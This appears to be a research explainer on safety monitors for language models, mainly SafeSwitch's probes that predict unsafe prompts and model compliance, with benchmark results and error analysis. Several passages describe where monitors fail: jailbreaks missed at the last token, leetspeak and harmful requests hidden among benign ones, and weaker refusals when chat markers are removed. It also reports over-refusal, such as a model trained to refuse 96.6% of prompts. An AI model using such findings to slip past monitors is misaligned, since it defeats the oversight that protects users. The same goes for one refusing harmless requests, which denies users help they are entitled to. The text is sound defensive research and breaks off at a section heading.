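# Two-stage monitoring of language-model prompts: is the request unsafe, and will the model comply?

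## The two questions a monitor can ask about a prompt

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A chat assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to continue a user's message with a helpful reply. Developers also train assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for phishing emails or bomb-making instructions, but this training sometimes fails. Companies therefore run extra software, known as a guardrail or monitor, that checks exchanges with the model and blocks those that look harmful. The model that answers the user is called the target model.

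Most monitors judge only whether the user's prompt requests harmful help. A monitor can also try to predict, before the target model replies, whether it would comply, meaning give the help in whole or in usable part. Blocking a prompt prevents very little if the model would refuse it anyway. SafeSwitch, a system introduced in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), scores each prompt on both questions and multiplies the scores.

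### From prompt to reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the generation of a reply into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it produces the rest one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

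The model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of typically several thousand numbers. These lists, called activations (or "hidden states" or "internal states" in some papers), carry information the model has extracted from the text so far. By the end of prefill, the model has computed activations for the entire prompt, and the user has not yet seen any of the reply.

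A monitor can intervene at several points. A "pre-model guard", the term used in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), checks only the prompt and can stop the exchange before the target model runs. A "post-model guard" runs after the reply is finished, so it has the most information, but the user must either wait for the check or see the text before the check is done.

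Other monitors read the reply as the model generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes one, Stream Qwen3Guard. It receives and labels the prompt at the same time as the target model receives it, then labels each token of the reply as it appears. It raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or borderline, so that one odd token does not cut off a reply. On 813 replies in which human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence, the first flagged token fell inside that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

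The end of prefill is the natural place for an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the target model's activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes one activation vector h and computes σ(w·h + b). Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016, when researchers used probes to find out what information a network holds and at which layer, and the use of probes as safety monitors came later.

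Probes add little computation because the target model has to compute its activations anyway. One linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has only 5,377 parameters, yet on a test of harmful and harmless prompts it did better than several general-purpose language models instructed to do the same job. That comparison somewhat favors the probe, since it had trained on data of the same kind and the language models had not. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a fairer test, in which probes trained on synthetic conversations did about as well as medium-sized language models on real conversations from other sources. However, someone who rents a model over the internet usually cannot see the activations that a probe needs.

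### Four cases

A prompt is safe or unsafe, and the target model complies or refuses. That gives four cases.

| | The target model complies | The target model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | A user asks how long to boil an egg and gets a time. There is nothing to catch. | A user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program) and gets a refusal about violence. This is over-refusal. |
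| Unsafe prompt | A user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret and gets working steps. This is a harmful reply. | A user asks the same thing and the model declines. The model's own training has done the job. |

An input classifier scores how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. It is meant to flag the whole bottom row, the unsafe prompts, and cannot distinguish the row's two cells. A check on the finished reply is meant to catch only harmful replies. A compliance predictor scores how likely the target model is to comply, before the full reply exists. Alone it is nearly useless as an alarm, since the model complies with almost everything harmless, but together with an input classifier it should single out the bottom-left cell in advance. The Qwen Team sees a related split in how people build test sets for guards. Some take a "trust-but-verify" approach and let borderline prompts through,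 assuming the model will handle them well. Others take a "prevent-at-source" approach and stop those prompts at the input.

The top-right cell is also a failure, because the user asked a legitimate question and got no answer, and this made nobody safer. Prompts that cause this failure tend to contain an alarming word, such as "bomb" in "How can I not bomb the test at school?", an example from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). A monitor causes the same failure when it blocks a harmless prompt that the model would have answered.

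The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The collection may still contain a few harmful prompts, so some of these refusals were probably right, and the rates of refusing harmless prompts are lower than these figures.

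Training a model to be safe can easily make it refuse harmless prompts. When the Qwen Team trained a small model with a reward only for safe output, its safety score rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least about 130 of the harmless ones. A second training run, with a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, produced a refusal rate of 5.3% and a safety score of 86.5%.

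Real replies don't always fit neatly into the table's columns. The Beam report sorts replies into refusals, pivots, clarifications and answers. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) includes a label for "comprehension failure", where the model did not understand the request. A reply that doesn't refuse may also give no harmful help. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an automatic grader labelled as harmful only 62% of the replies in which an untuned model did not refuse an unsafe prompt. Any figure for compliance therefore depends on how the experimenters counted replies that neither refuse nor give harmful help.

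### Guard models, and why refusal needs its own label

The grader in that experiment was WildGuard, a guard model (a separate language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe). Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained it to label separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Most open guards of the time had no label for refusal. That label is needed for prompts like the Python question, where a correct answer and a misplaced refusal are both harmless, so a label for harm in the reply cannot distinguish them.

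Rao and colleagues also tested a shortcut that counts a harmful reply as compliance and a safe reply as refusal. They applied it to Llama Guard 2, a guard from Meta, and scored the result by F1 (explained below; 100 is perfect). The shortcut scored 85.0 on harmful prompts alone. When they added harmless prompts that look dangerous, it fell to 64.1, while WildGuard, which has a separate refusal label, scored 92.8. Human annotators also agreed more on refusal (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on harm in the prompt (0.55) or harm in the reply (0.50).

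WildGuard is an old model, but newer guards still follow its scheme. The generative version of Qwen3Guard labels a prompt or reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also labels whether a reply is a refusal. *PolyGuard*, which mozilla.ai distributes in its library of guardrails, gives the same three signals as WildGuard in 17 languages. All of these guards need the reply to label a refusal, whereas a compliance predictor must work without it.

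### The probability of a harmful reply

If a harmful reply is one that complies with an unsafe prompt, then

P(harmful reply) = P(unsafe prompt) × P(compliance given an unsafe prompt).

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen, and it holds exactly whether or not they are independent.

Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive, 20 of them unsafe, and the model complies with 3 of the 20. Then P(unsafe prompt) is 0.02, P(compliance given an unsafe prompt) is 0.15, and their product is 0.003, or three harmful replies per thousand prompts. The compliance rate must be measured on unsafe prompts only. If the model also answers 960 of the 980 safe prompts, its overall compliance rate is 96.3%, and multiplying by that figure would predict about 19 harmful replies instead of 3. Han and colleagues write the second term as the probability of compliance, but they describe it as the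 tendency to comply with unsafe instructions, which is the correct quantity for the formula.

A monitor calculates the same product for each prompt, using estimates instead of known rates. A prompt that scores 0.95 for being unsafe and 0.05 for compliance gets about 0.05 overall, while one that scores 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.56. A monitor that scored only whether the request is unsafe would rank the first prompt higher.

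The formula leaves out harmful replies to safe prompts, such as a dangerous dose in answer to an innocent question about medicine. These replies do occur, and neither an input classifier nor a compliance predictor is built to catch them. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a comparison of six models on 600 prompts, measures them separately from harmful replies to harmful prompts.

Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the request and on the policy of whoever is judging it, not on the target model. Policies differ, which is why Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label. Compliance varies between models, so a label on the prompt alone cannot predict which models will comply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected replies from seven models to about 6,000 prompts, and only 18 prompts drew a harmful reply from all seven. Another 43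 drew harmful replies from all three models in Google's Gemma family and from no other model.

Compliance also changes between versions of the same product. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions before them. A compliance predictor fitted to an older version may therefore be wrong about its successor.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured P(compliance given an unsafe prompt) by sending 647 harmful requests from public test sets to Gemma-4-31B, eight times each. The model complied at least once with 60 of them, or 9.3%. Counting one success in eight tries as compliance favors the attacker, so the rate for a single try must be lower. Real users may also word their requests differently from test sets.

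### Counting hits and errors

Papers on monitors report a handful of standard measures:

- Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the monitor flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.
- AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.
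- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

Recall, precision, F1 and the false-positive rate all depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Karne sets each threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, which makes the monitors' recall comparable. AUROC and AUPRC summarize performance across all thresholds. They can differ considerably for the same classifier because AUPRC depends on precision, which falls when the thing to be found is rare, while rarity does not affect AUROC. A probe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) that sorts harmful prompts into ten kinds of harm has an AUROC of 0.937 and an AUPRC of 0.828.

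When unsafe prompts are rare, as in ordinary traffic, even a fairly accurate guard can flag more safe prompts than unsafe ones. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards, found that one of the better ones, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, in the example of 1,000 prompts, the guard would flag 18 of the 20 unsafe prompts and 89 of the 980 safe ones. Its recall would be 90%, but its precision would be 17% and its F1 28%. Benchmark prompts are harder than everyday ones, so a real deployment should see fewer false alarms, though safe prompts would still far outnumber unsafe ones.

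The target model would have answered 3 of the 20 unsafe prompts. Suppose the 18 that the guard flagged include 2 of those 3. The other 16 are redundant flags, because the model would have refused those prompts anyway. The 89 flags on safe prompts are false alarms. Recall on answered prompts, the share of the model's would-be harmful replies that the guard prevents, is 2 out of 3, well below the 90% recall on all unsafe prompts.

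Papers use "false positive" for both kinds of flag, which makes their numbers hard to compare. In tests of guard models such as TRACE, a false positive is a flag on safe content, so the example has 89. Han and colleagues label each prompt by whether the model's reply was harmful. By that rule, a flag on a refused prompt is also a false positive, which raises the guard's total to 105 and lowers its precision to 2%.

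A false alarm denies help to someone who asked for nothing wrong, while a redundant flag mostly replaces one refusal with another. A redundant flag can still be useful, because a company might want a record of who keeps asking for nerve agents, and a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the next try. Karne's claim that such a catch "adds nothing" is therefore a little strong, although Karne's method accounts for retries at least partly, since it counts a prompt as refused only if none of the eight replies complied.

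## SafeSwitch: two probes inside one model

SafeSwitch computes both scores from the target model's own activations. When their product is high, it replaces the model's output layer with one that writes refusals. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished system. The paper is the final version of the "Polar Star" draft and appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural-language processing conference.

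Ordinary safety training changes the model for every prompt, harmful or not, and can make it refuse harmless prompts and do worse at unrelated tasks. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which too much training on human feedback cut performance by up to 45% on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. SafeSwitch is designed to avoid this side effect by leaving the model unchanged unless a prompt triggers the switch.

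### Two boundaries in the activations

Han and colleagues first checked whether the activations contain the information that such a switch needs. They had Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, reply to safe and unsafe prompts. They then sorted the prompts into safe ones, unsafe ones that the model refused, and unsafe ones that it answered. For each prompt, they took the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 (the final layer). Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers. To plot the vectors, they reduced each one to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

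The three groups overlap at layer 8 and separate in later layers. Each plot has two boundaries, one between safe and unsafe prompts and one between refused and answered prompts. In the late layers, the boundaries are nearly perpendicular. Plots for three other models (Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and Ministral-8B) look much the same.

SafeSwitch concludes from this that recognizing an unsafe prompt and deciding whether to refuse it are two largely independent processes in the model. The plots are weak evidence for that. They reduce 4,096 dimensions to two, and lines that are perpendicular in the projection may not be perpendicular in the full space. Two properties can also lie along perpendicular directions and still be correlated. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are perpendicular, yet taller people tend to weigh more. It is also unclear how well the boundaries separate the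 groups, because the sentence that should give their accuracy is missing the number. Later experiments tested more directly whether models encode harm and refusal separately. The SafeSwitch method requires only that small classifiers can read both properties from the activations.

### The probes and their training data

Each probe is a small neural network that takes one activation vector, passes it through a hidden layer of 64 units, and outputs a probability. On Llama, each probe has about 262,000 parameters. Size makes little difference. SafeSwitch compares seven designs for a single probe that predicts harmful replies directly. With harmful replies as the positive class, a purely linear probe reached an F1 of 84.2%, the 64-unit design 85.4%, and the best of the much larger designs 86.2%.

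The dataset has 11,000 prompts, 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. The unsafe prompts come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request and 20 techniques for disguising or justifying the requests, such as role play and appeals to authority. Some of the safe prompts are questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

GPT-4o wrote the other safe prompts by replacing the harmful words in each SORRY-Bench prompt while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbor's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party. This was meant to stop the probes from relying on writing style. But the rewriting removes the alarming words along with the harm, so a probe can score well on these pairs by reacting to words like "poison". Han and colleagues wanted pairs closer in meaning, but found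 that even GPT-4o struggled with fine distinctions of safety.

Each prompt gets two labels. The label for the input probe depends only on where the prompt came from. SORRY-Bench prompts count as unsafe, and rewrites and SQuAD questions count as safe. For the compliance label, the target model replies to the prompt, and a Mistral-7B fine-tuned for this job judges whether the reply complies. A reply counts as harmful if the prompt is unsafe and the judge finds that the reply complies.

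The model always picked the most probable next token in these experiments, so each prompt has exactly one reply. The compliance score therefore expresses the probe's uncertainty about a fixed outcome, not how often the model would comply if a user sent the same prompt repeatedly. That frequency matters for a chat product that picks its tokens partly at random.

### The product rule

SafeSwitch combines the two scores for a prompt x as

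p_unsafe(x) = p_unsafe_instr(x) × p_compliance(x),

where p_unsafe_instr is the input probe's score and p_compliance is the compliance probe's. It switches to refusal when p_unsafe is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72 and trigger the switch, while 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36 and do not. Both scores have to be above 0.5, and even 0.7 and 0.7 fall just short at 0.49. In their early draft, Han and colleagues point out that an operator can move the threshold, but all their benchmark results use 0.5. Other ways of combining two scores have different costs, which a later section compares.

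The product is exact only if the second factor is the probability of compliance given an unsafe prompt. To learn that probability, the compliance probe would need to be trained only on unsafe prompts. In their appendix, Han and colleagues describe labeling every prompt-reply pair for compliance, including those with safe prompts, and they don't mention leaving the safe ones out. The probe therefore seems to have learned the probability of compliance across all prompts, safe and unsafe.

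This is a problem for borderline prompts, but it makes little difference when the input probe's score is near 0 or 1. If a prompt is plainly safe, the first factor is close to zero and the second hardly affects the product. If it is plainly unsafe, the compliance probe was trained mostly on unsafe prompts with similar activations, so its score is about right.

Take a group of prompts that look alike to the probes. A share p of them are unsafe, and the model complies with a share c of the unsafe ones and with all the safe ones. The true probability of a harmful reply is pc. A compliance probe trained on everything learns pc + (1 − p), because it also counts the safe prompts that the model answers. The product is then p(pc + 1 − p), which is too high by

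p(1 − p)(1 − c).

With p = 0.8 and c = 0.55, the true probability is 0.44 and the product is about 0.51, so the switch turns on when it should stay off. The excess is at most 0.25 and disappears as p approaches 0 or 1. If SafeSwitch has this flaw, it leans toward unnecessary refusals on borderline prompts. The SafeSwitch paper reports F1 for its probes but does not compare their scores with actual frequencies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

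### What layers and tokens add

At the end of prefill, every kind of probe does better in deeper layers. In the last few layers of Llama, F1 is above 85%. The two-stage probe beats the direct probe by at least 4 points.

The labels probably explain the gap. The direct probe must put safe prompts and refused unsafe prompts into one class, "no harmful reply", although their activations look different. The two-stage version learns separately whether the request is unsafe and whether the model will comply. Its larger number of parameters is unlikely to explain the gap, because making the direct probe much larger improved it only a little.

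Han and colleagues then let the model write a few tokens and read the activations at the newest one. The compliance probe improved and the input probe got worse. The first words of a reply, such as "I can't help" or "Here's an overview", often show whether the model will comply. Whether the prompt is harmful depends on the prompt alone, but the activations at a reply token also carry information about the reply, which Han and colleagues describe in their early draft as noise for the input probe.

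SafeSwitch can therefore take the input score at the end of prefill and the compliance score three tokens later. Combining the two scores gives an F1 above 87% on all four models and above 90% on Llama. The difference in reading positions is a better argument for two probes than the angles in the plots, because a direct probe reads the activations at only one position, and the best position for one of its two predictions is a bad one for the other.

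To compare layers and tokens on one scale, the authors define the cost of a reading as

T = i + l/L,

where i is the number of tokens the model has written, l is the layer that the probe reads, and L is the number of layers in the model. One unit is a full pass through the model. Reading layer 16 of Llama's 32 at the end of prefill costs 0.5, reading the last layer costs 1, and reading the last layer after three tokens costs 4. The probes are so small that the formula leaves them out.

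F1 rises with T and then levels off. The authors fit the curve

F1 = U − A / 2^(T/B),

in which U is the ceiling, A sets how far below it the curve starts, and B is the amount of extra computation that halves the remaining gap. For Llama, B is 0.19, or about six layers. By the end of prefill the gap has halved five times, and there is not much left for further tokens to add. The ceilings are 90.7% for Llama, 90.9% for Ministral, 88.0% for Qwen and 87.4% for Yi. The fit is close for all four models (R² above 0.95), though a curve with three adjustable numbers usually fits a smooth rise well.

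The data behind these curves include a probe that reads the activations after the reply is finished. F1 still levels off around 90%, even though there is nothing left to predict. The remaining errors probably have other causes, such as the input labels, the small size of the probes, or mistakes by the model that judged compliance.

T is a slightly misleading measure of a monitor's overhead. It counts prefill as one unit whether the prompt is ten words long or ten thousand, and it includes reply tokens that the model would have written anyway. When SafeSwitch does not intervene, the three tokens are the beginning of the reply, and the only overhead for the user is a short wait before they appear. With the full system, reading after three tokens gave better results than reading at the end of prefill on every benchmark. Reading after five tokens instead of three improved results little and sometimes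 made them worse.

### The refusal head

A language model multiplies its final activation vector by a large matrix, called the head, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those scores into probabilities. SafeSwitch keeps a second version of this matrix, called the refusal head, and replaces the original head with it whenever p_unsafe is above 0.5.

To train the refusal head, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals, each with an explanation, to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and a second benchmark, TrustLLM. They trained the copied matrix, which makes up about 6% of the model's parameters, on those refusals and froze the rest of the model. The activations from prefill therefore remain valid after a switch, so the model does not have to process the prompt again.

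SafeSwitch makes refusals more informative. GPT-4 judged whether each refusal gave a reason, and the share that did rose from 33% to 70% for Llama and from 33% to 80% for Yi. Qwen and Ministral already explained about 95% of their refusals, and rose to 99% or more. In one example, Llama originally answered a question about how people distribute explicit content with "I can't help with that request." With SafeSwitch, it still declined but added that discussing such methods could encourage harmful behavior.

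A false alarm does less damage in this design than in one that blocks the prompt outright, because a model with the refusal head on can still answer. How often it answers varies a lot between models. With the refusal head always on, Llama's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, falls from 68.1% to 66.9%, while Ministral's falls from 58.4% to 25.1%.

### Results on four models

The SafeSwitch paper tests the complete system on five benchmarks. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain unsafe prompts, and the score is the share of prompts the model complies with, so lower is better. XSTest measures over-refusal with safe prompts that look dangerous, and a higher score means fewer wrong refusals. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of open-ended instructions for which a judge model rates the answer above GPT-4's. Each cell below shows the original model's score, then the score with SafeSwitch.

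| Model | SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | TrustLLM (lower is better) | XSTest | AlpacaEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.11 → 6.56 | 19.19 → 7.57 | 73.50 → 62.50 | 32.58 → 30.60 | 68.10 → 68.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.56 → 11.11 | 28.12 → 8.98 | 70.50 → 61.50 | 37.88 → 34.88 | 53.70 → 53.70 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.78 → 9.00 | 36.80 → 9.53 | 74.00 → 54.00 | 28.60 → 26.98 | 44.55 → 44.55 |
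| Ministral-8B | 80.89 → 7.56 | 37.12 → 12.63 | 79.00 → 55.50 | 37.69 → 32.17 | 58.40 → 58.40 |

Han and colleagues summarize this as a reduction in harmful output of about 80%. That figure averages a drop in compliance of about 88% on SORRY-Bench, which supplied the unsafe prompts for training the probes, and about 67% on TrustLLM, which did not.

SafeSwitch's main drawback is lower XSTest scores, with Llama losing 11 points and Ministral 23.5. Much of the difference between the models comes from the refusal head. When it is always on, Llama still scores 36.5 on XSTest but Ministral scores 2, so a false alarm on Ministral nearly always leads to a refusal.

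The TriviaQA score hardly changes, but TriviaQA is an easy test for SafeSwitch because its questions resemble the SQuAD questions that the probes were trained on as examples of safe prompts.

One baseline for SafeSwitch is a safety prompt, an instruction which tells the model that the request is likely to contain unsafe intentions and that it must refuse anything harmful. On average, compliance on SORRY-Bench is 30 points lower with SafeSwitch than with this prompt, and the AlpacaEval score is 7 points higher. On Llama the two cause about the same over-refusal (62.5 for SafeSwitch, 63.5 for the prompt), but the prompt only reduces SORRY-Bench compliance to 49.4%. The prompt is a weak baseline, though, because it treats every user as suspect. It still does better than SafeSwitch in a few cases, such as on TrustLLM, where Ministral complies with 10.7% of prompts under the safety prompt and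 12.6% under SafeSwitch.

The paper also compares SafeSwitch with Circuit Breaker, a 2024 method that trains the model itself so that its activations change when it is producing unsafe output. A Llama model trained this way on SafeSwitch's training data complied with 25.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts and 11.6% of TrustLLM prompts, both higher than SafeSwitch's rates. Circuit Breaker scored slightly better on AlpacaEval, 31.1 to 30.6. The comparison leaves out XSTest, the benchmark on which SafeSwitch loses the most.

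SafeSwitch also works on top of other safety training. Adding it to a Llama 2 model treated with RepNoise, a method that tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model, reduced compliance on SORRY-Bench from 35.3% to 7.6%. The XSTest score fell only slightly, from 32.5 to 30.0, but the RepNoise model was already refusing most of XSTest's harmless prompts.

The paper does not test SafeSwitch with the input probe alone, which would be the most useful comparison for judging the two-stage idea. The original models comply with between 58% and 81% of SORRY-Bench prompts. Because they refuse so few, a monitor that ignored compliance and flagged every unsafe prompt would do nearly as well on that benchmark. The 4-point gain over the direct probe is evidence that splitting the prediction helps, but the benchmark table doesn't show how much of the final result depends on the compliance probe.

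### Where the probes go wrong

Han and colleagues also counted the probes' errors on each benchmark and averaged the counts over the four models. The false positives are redundant flags on the two unsafe benchmarks and false alarms on the other three.

| Benchmark | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 2.63 | 6.96 |
| TrustLLM | 12.23 | 7.82 |
| XSTest | 21.38 | none possible |
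| AlpacaEval | 9.66 | none possible |
| TriviaQA | 1.06 | none possible |

The false-negative rates in the first two rows are similar, although TrustLLM has far fewer harmful replies to miss. The percentages appear to be shares of all prompts in each benchmark, because that reading matches the full system's results. On TrustLLM, the probes miss 7.8% of prompts, and up to 2.6% more get past the refusal head even when it is always on. This is consistent with the 9.7% of prompts that the models comply with on average when using SafeSwitch.

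Without SafeSwitch, the four models comply with an average of 30.3% of TrustLLM prompts. If the probes miss 7.8 of those 30.3 percentage points, their recall on answered prompts is about 74%. The same calculation gives 90% on SORRY-Bench. About a third of all flags on TrustLLM are redundant, and F1 is roughly 69% there, compared with 93% on SORRY-Bench. If the percentages are instead calculated separately for harmless and harmful replies, F1 on TrustLLM rises to about 84%, still well below the SORRY-Bench figure. On either reading, the headline F1 of over 90% holds for prompts like those in the training data and drops on others.

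The false alarms on AlpacaEval are a bigger obstacle to using the system as it stands. AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions, and the probes flag almost one in ten of them. At that rate, a stream of 1,000 prompts, 980 of them safe, would produce about 95 false alarms. SafeSwitch would need a much higher threshold to reach the 1% false-alarm rate that Karne allows each monitor, and Han and colleagues do not report how many harmful replies it would catch at that threshold.

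The compliance probe cannot correct these false alarms. The model complies with harmless prompts, so an accurate compliance score is close to 1, and the product of the two scores is about as high as the input probe's mistaken score. The second stage can only remove redundant flags, which do little harm in this system.

Some of the false alarms fit the suspicion that the probes react to alarming words. The paper's examples include questions about killing a mosquito, bombing the enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3, and how Jim Crow laws discriminated against Black people. A fourth example was an unsafe request for something toxic in "leetspeak", a style that replaces letters with digits and symbols. The second stage failed here because the compliance probe predicted an answer and the model refused.

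The probes also miss harmful requests mixed in with innocent ones. For example, they did not flag a prompt that asked the model to explain quantum computers, reverse a linked list (a programming exercise), and write a disparaging remark about someone's parenting.

Errors are also more common in the SORRY-Bench categories where the model complies most often, which are the categories with the most unsafe responses to catch. Accuracy is lowest for environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. SafeSwitch suggests that such requests are deceptive, or that the topics are rare in the models' training data.

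A simpler explanation is that many people would not consider some of these requests harmful. One of the harmful prompts that the probes missed asks, in a folksy dialect, for a sign praising Shinto. SORRY-Bench counts requests to promote a religion as unsafe, along with requests for medical, legal and financial advice. If a model's training never treated such requests as a problem, the model will answer them, and its activations may contain little that a probe could use to detect them. Part of the fall in Llama's compliance on the benchmark, from 58.1% to 6.6%, may also come from refusing requests that a company would want its assistant to answer.

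### How far the results carry

The training and test material overlap. SORRY-Bench supplied prompts for both probes, the refusal head and the evaluation, and TrustLLM supplied them for the refusal head and the evaluation. Han and colleagues describe an 80–20 split for the probes' data but not for the refusal head's.

The SafeSwitch paper tested the refusal head on unfamiliar prompts by training it on one benchmark at a time, with the probes unchanged. With a head trained only on SORRY-Bench, compliance on TrustLLM fell from 19.2% to 8.9% for Llama and from 37.1% to 20.6% for Ministral, but only from 28.1% to 26.1% for Qwen and from 36.8% to 34.3% for Yi. The paper says the system generalizes well in these tests, which is hard to accept for Qwen and Yi. A stranger result, which the paper doesn't explain, is that a head trained only on TrustLLM did no better on TrustLLM for Yi and barely better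 for Qwen, whereas a head trained on both benchmarks brought compliance below 10% for each.

Tests on four other sets of unsafe prompts, not used in training, provide better evidence, though they covered only Llama. Compliance fell from 12.0% to 1.3% on HEx-PHI, from 12.8% to 4.2% on Aya, from 4% to 0% on Malicious Instruct and from 6% to 1% on HarmBench. The original model already refused most of these prompts, so the improvements rest on fairly small numbers of replies. Still, they suggest that the probes learned more than the peculiarities of SORRY-Bench.

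The models all date from 2024, and the main four have 7 to 9 billion parameters. SafeSwitch also tests two other sizes of Yi. In the 34-billion-parameter version, compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 67.3% to 7.7%, much as in the smaller versions, and the loss on XSTest was 14 points instead of 20 or more. The AlpacaEval score rose slightly. These results are encouraging, but one family of models is weak evidence for a trend with size. None of these models writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as many newer ones do. In a model that does, the first three tokens would belong to the reasoning, and a compliance probe might have to run much later to get a useful signal.

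The experiments also don't show whether the probes would withstand deliberate attacks. SORRY-Bench includes 20 ways of disguising a request, but these are fixed and public, and nobody tried to write prompts specifically to fool the probes.

Han and colleagues suspected that their input probe might miss information from earlier tokens because it reads the activations only at the last token of the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, examined this with similar probes on three models. The probes, trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, caught most plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and flagged some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Widening the probes' middle layer did not reliably help.

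In many of the missed jailbreaks, the same probe gave a high score at an earlier token of the prompt but not at the last one. Doda found that taking the highest score over all the tokens flags far too many safe prompts. A small statistical model that tracks how the activations change from token to token caught many of the missed jailbreaks with fewer false alarms. A monitor could run this statistical model at the end of prefill, before the reply begins.

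## Do models represent harm and refusal separately?

SafeSwitch's plots suggest that a model's activations separately encode whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by altering the activations and observing how the replies changed.

Earlier work had mostly treated harm and refusal as one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction in the activations that controls refusal, and removing it makes a model answer harmful requests. But for its test and validation sets, the paper kept only harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse and harmless prompts that it was likely to answer. Harm and refusal always go together in data filtered this way, so it can't show which of the two a direction represents. Harmful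 requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses could help distinguish them, but the filter removes those prompts.

### Two positions in the input

Chat software wraps each message in markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the closing markers. Both sets of activations can draw on the entire request, because each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it.

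Removing the closing markers made the models refuse less often. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) refused 100% of requests with the markers and 85.3% without them. The rate fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 (8 billion) and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 (7 billion). Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the models form much of their refusal while processing the markers. But models may behave less predictably in general when their input lacks markers that they always saw in training, so this result alone is weak evidence for that interpretation.

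The clustering test is more informative. At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and separately those of harmless prompts that it answered. Call the two averages μ₁ and μ₂. They then scored the activation h of a new prompt as

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

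The new prompts were harmful requests that the model had answered, mostly from SORRY-Bench, and harmless requests that it had refused, from XSTest. The answered harmful requests should land near μ₁ if the activations group prompts by harm, and near μ₂ if they group prompts by the model's decision.

The prompts grouped by harm at the end of the instruction in all three models. They grouped by refusal at the end of the whole input, although in Llama 2 they did so only in the later layers. The researchers repeated the test at every token between the two positions and at two tokens before them. The end of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of mishandled prompt grouped by harm in all three models.

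This test uses average scores, so it doesn't show how many individual prompts fall on the wrong side. It also doesn't show that the two signals are independent. Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all layers to get one harm score and one refusal score per prompt, and the two scores were correlated on prompts that Llama 2 handled correctly. The scores diverged mainly when the model made a mistake. Harmless prompts that it refused had low harm scores, and many harmful prompts that it answered still had positive harm scores.

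### Changing judged harm without changing refusal

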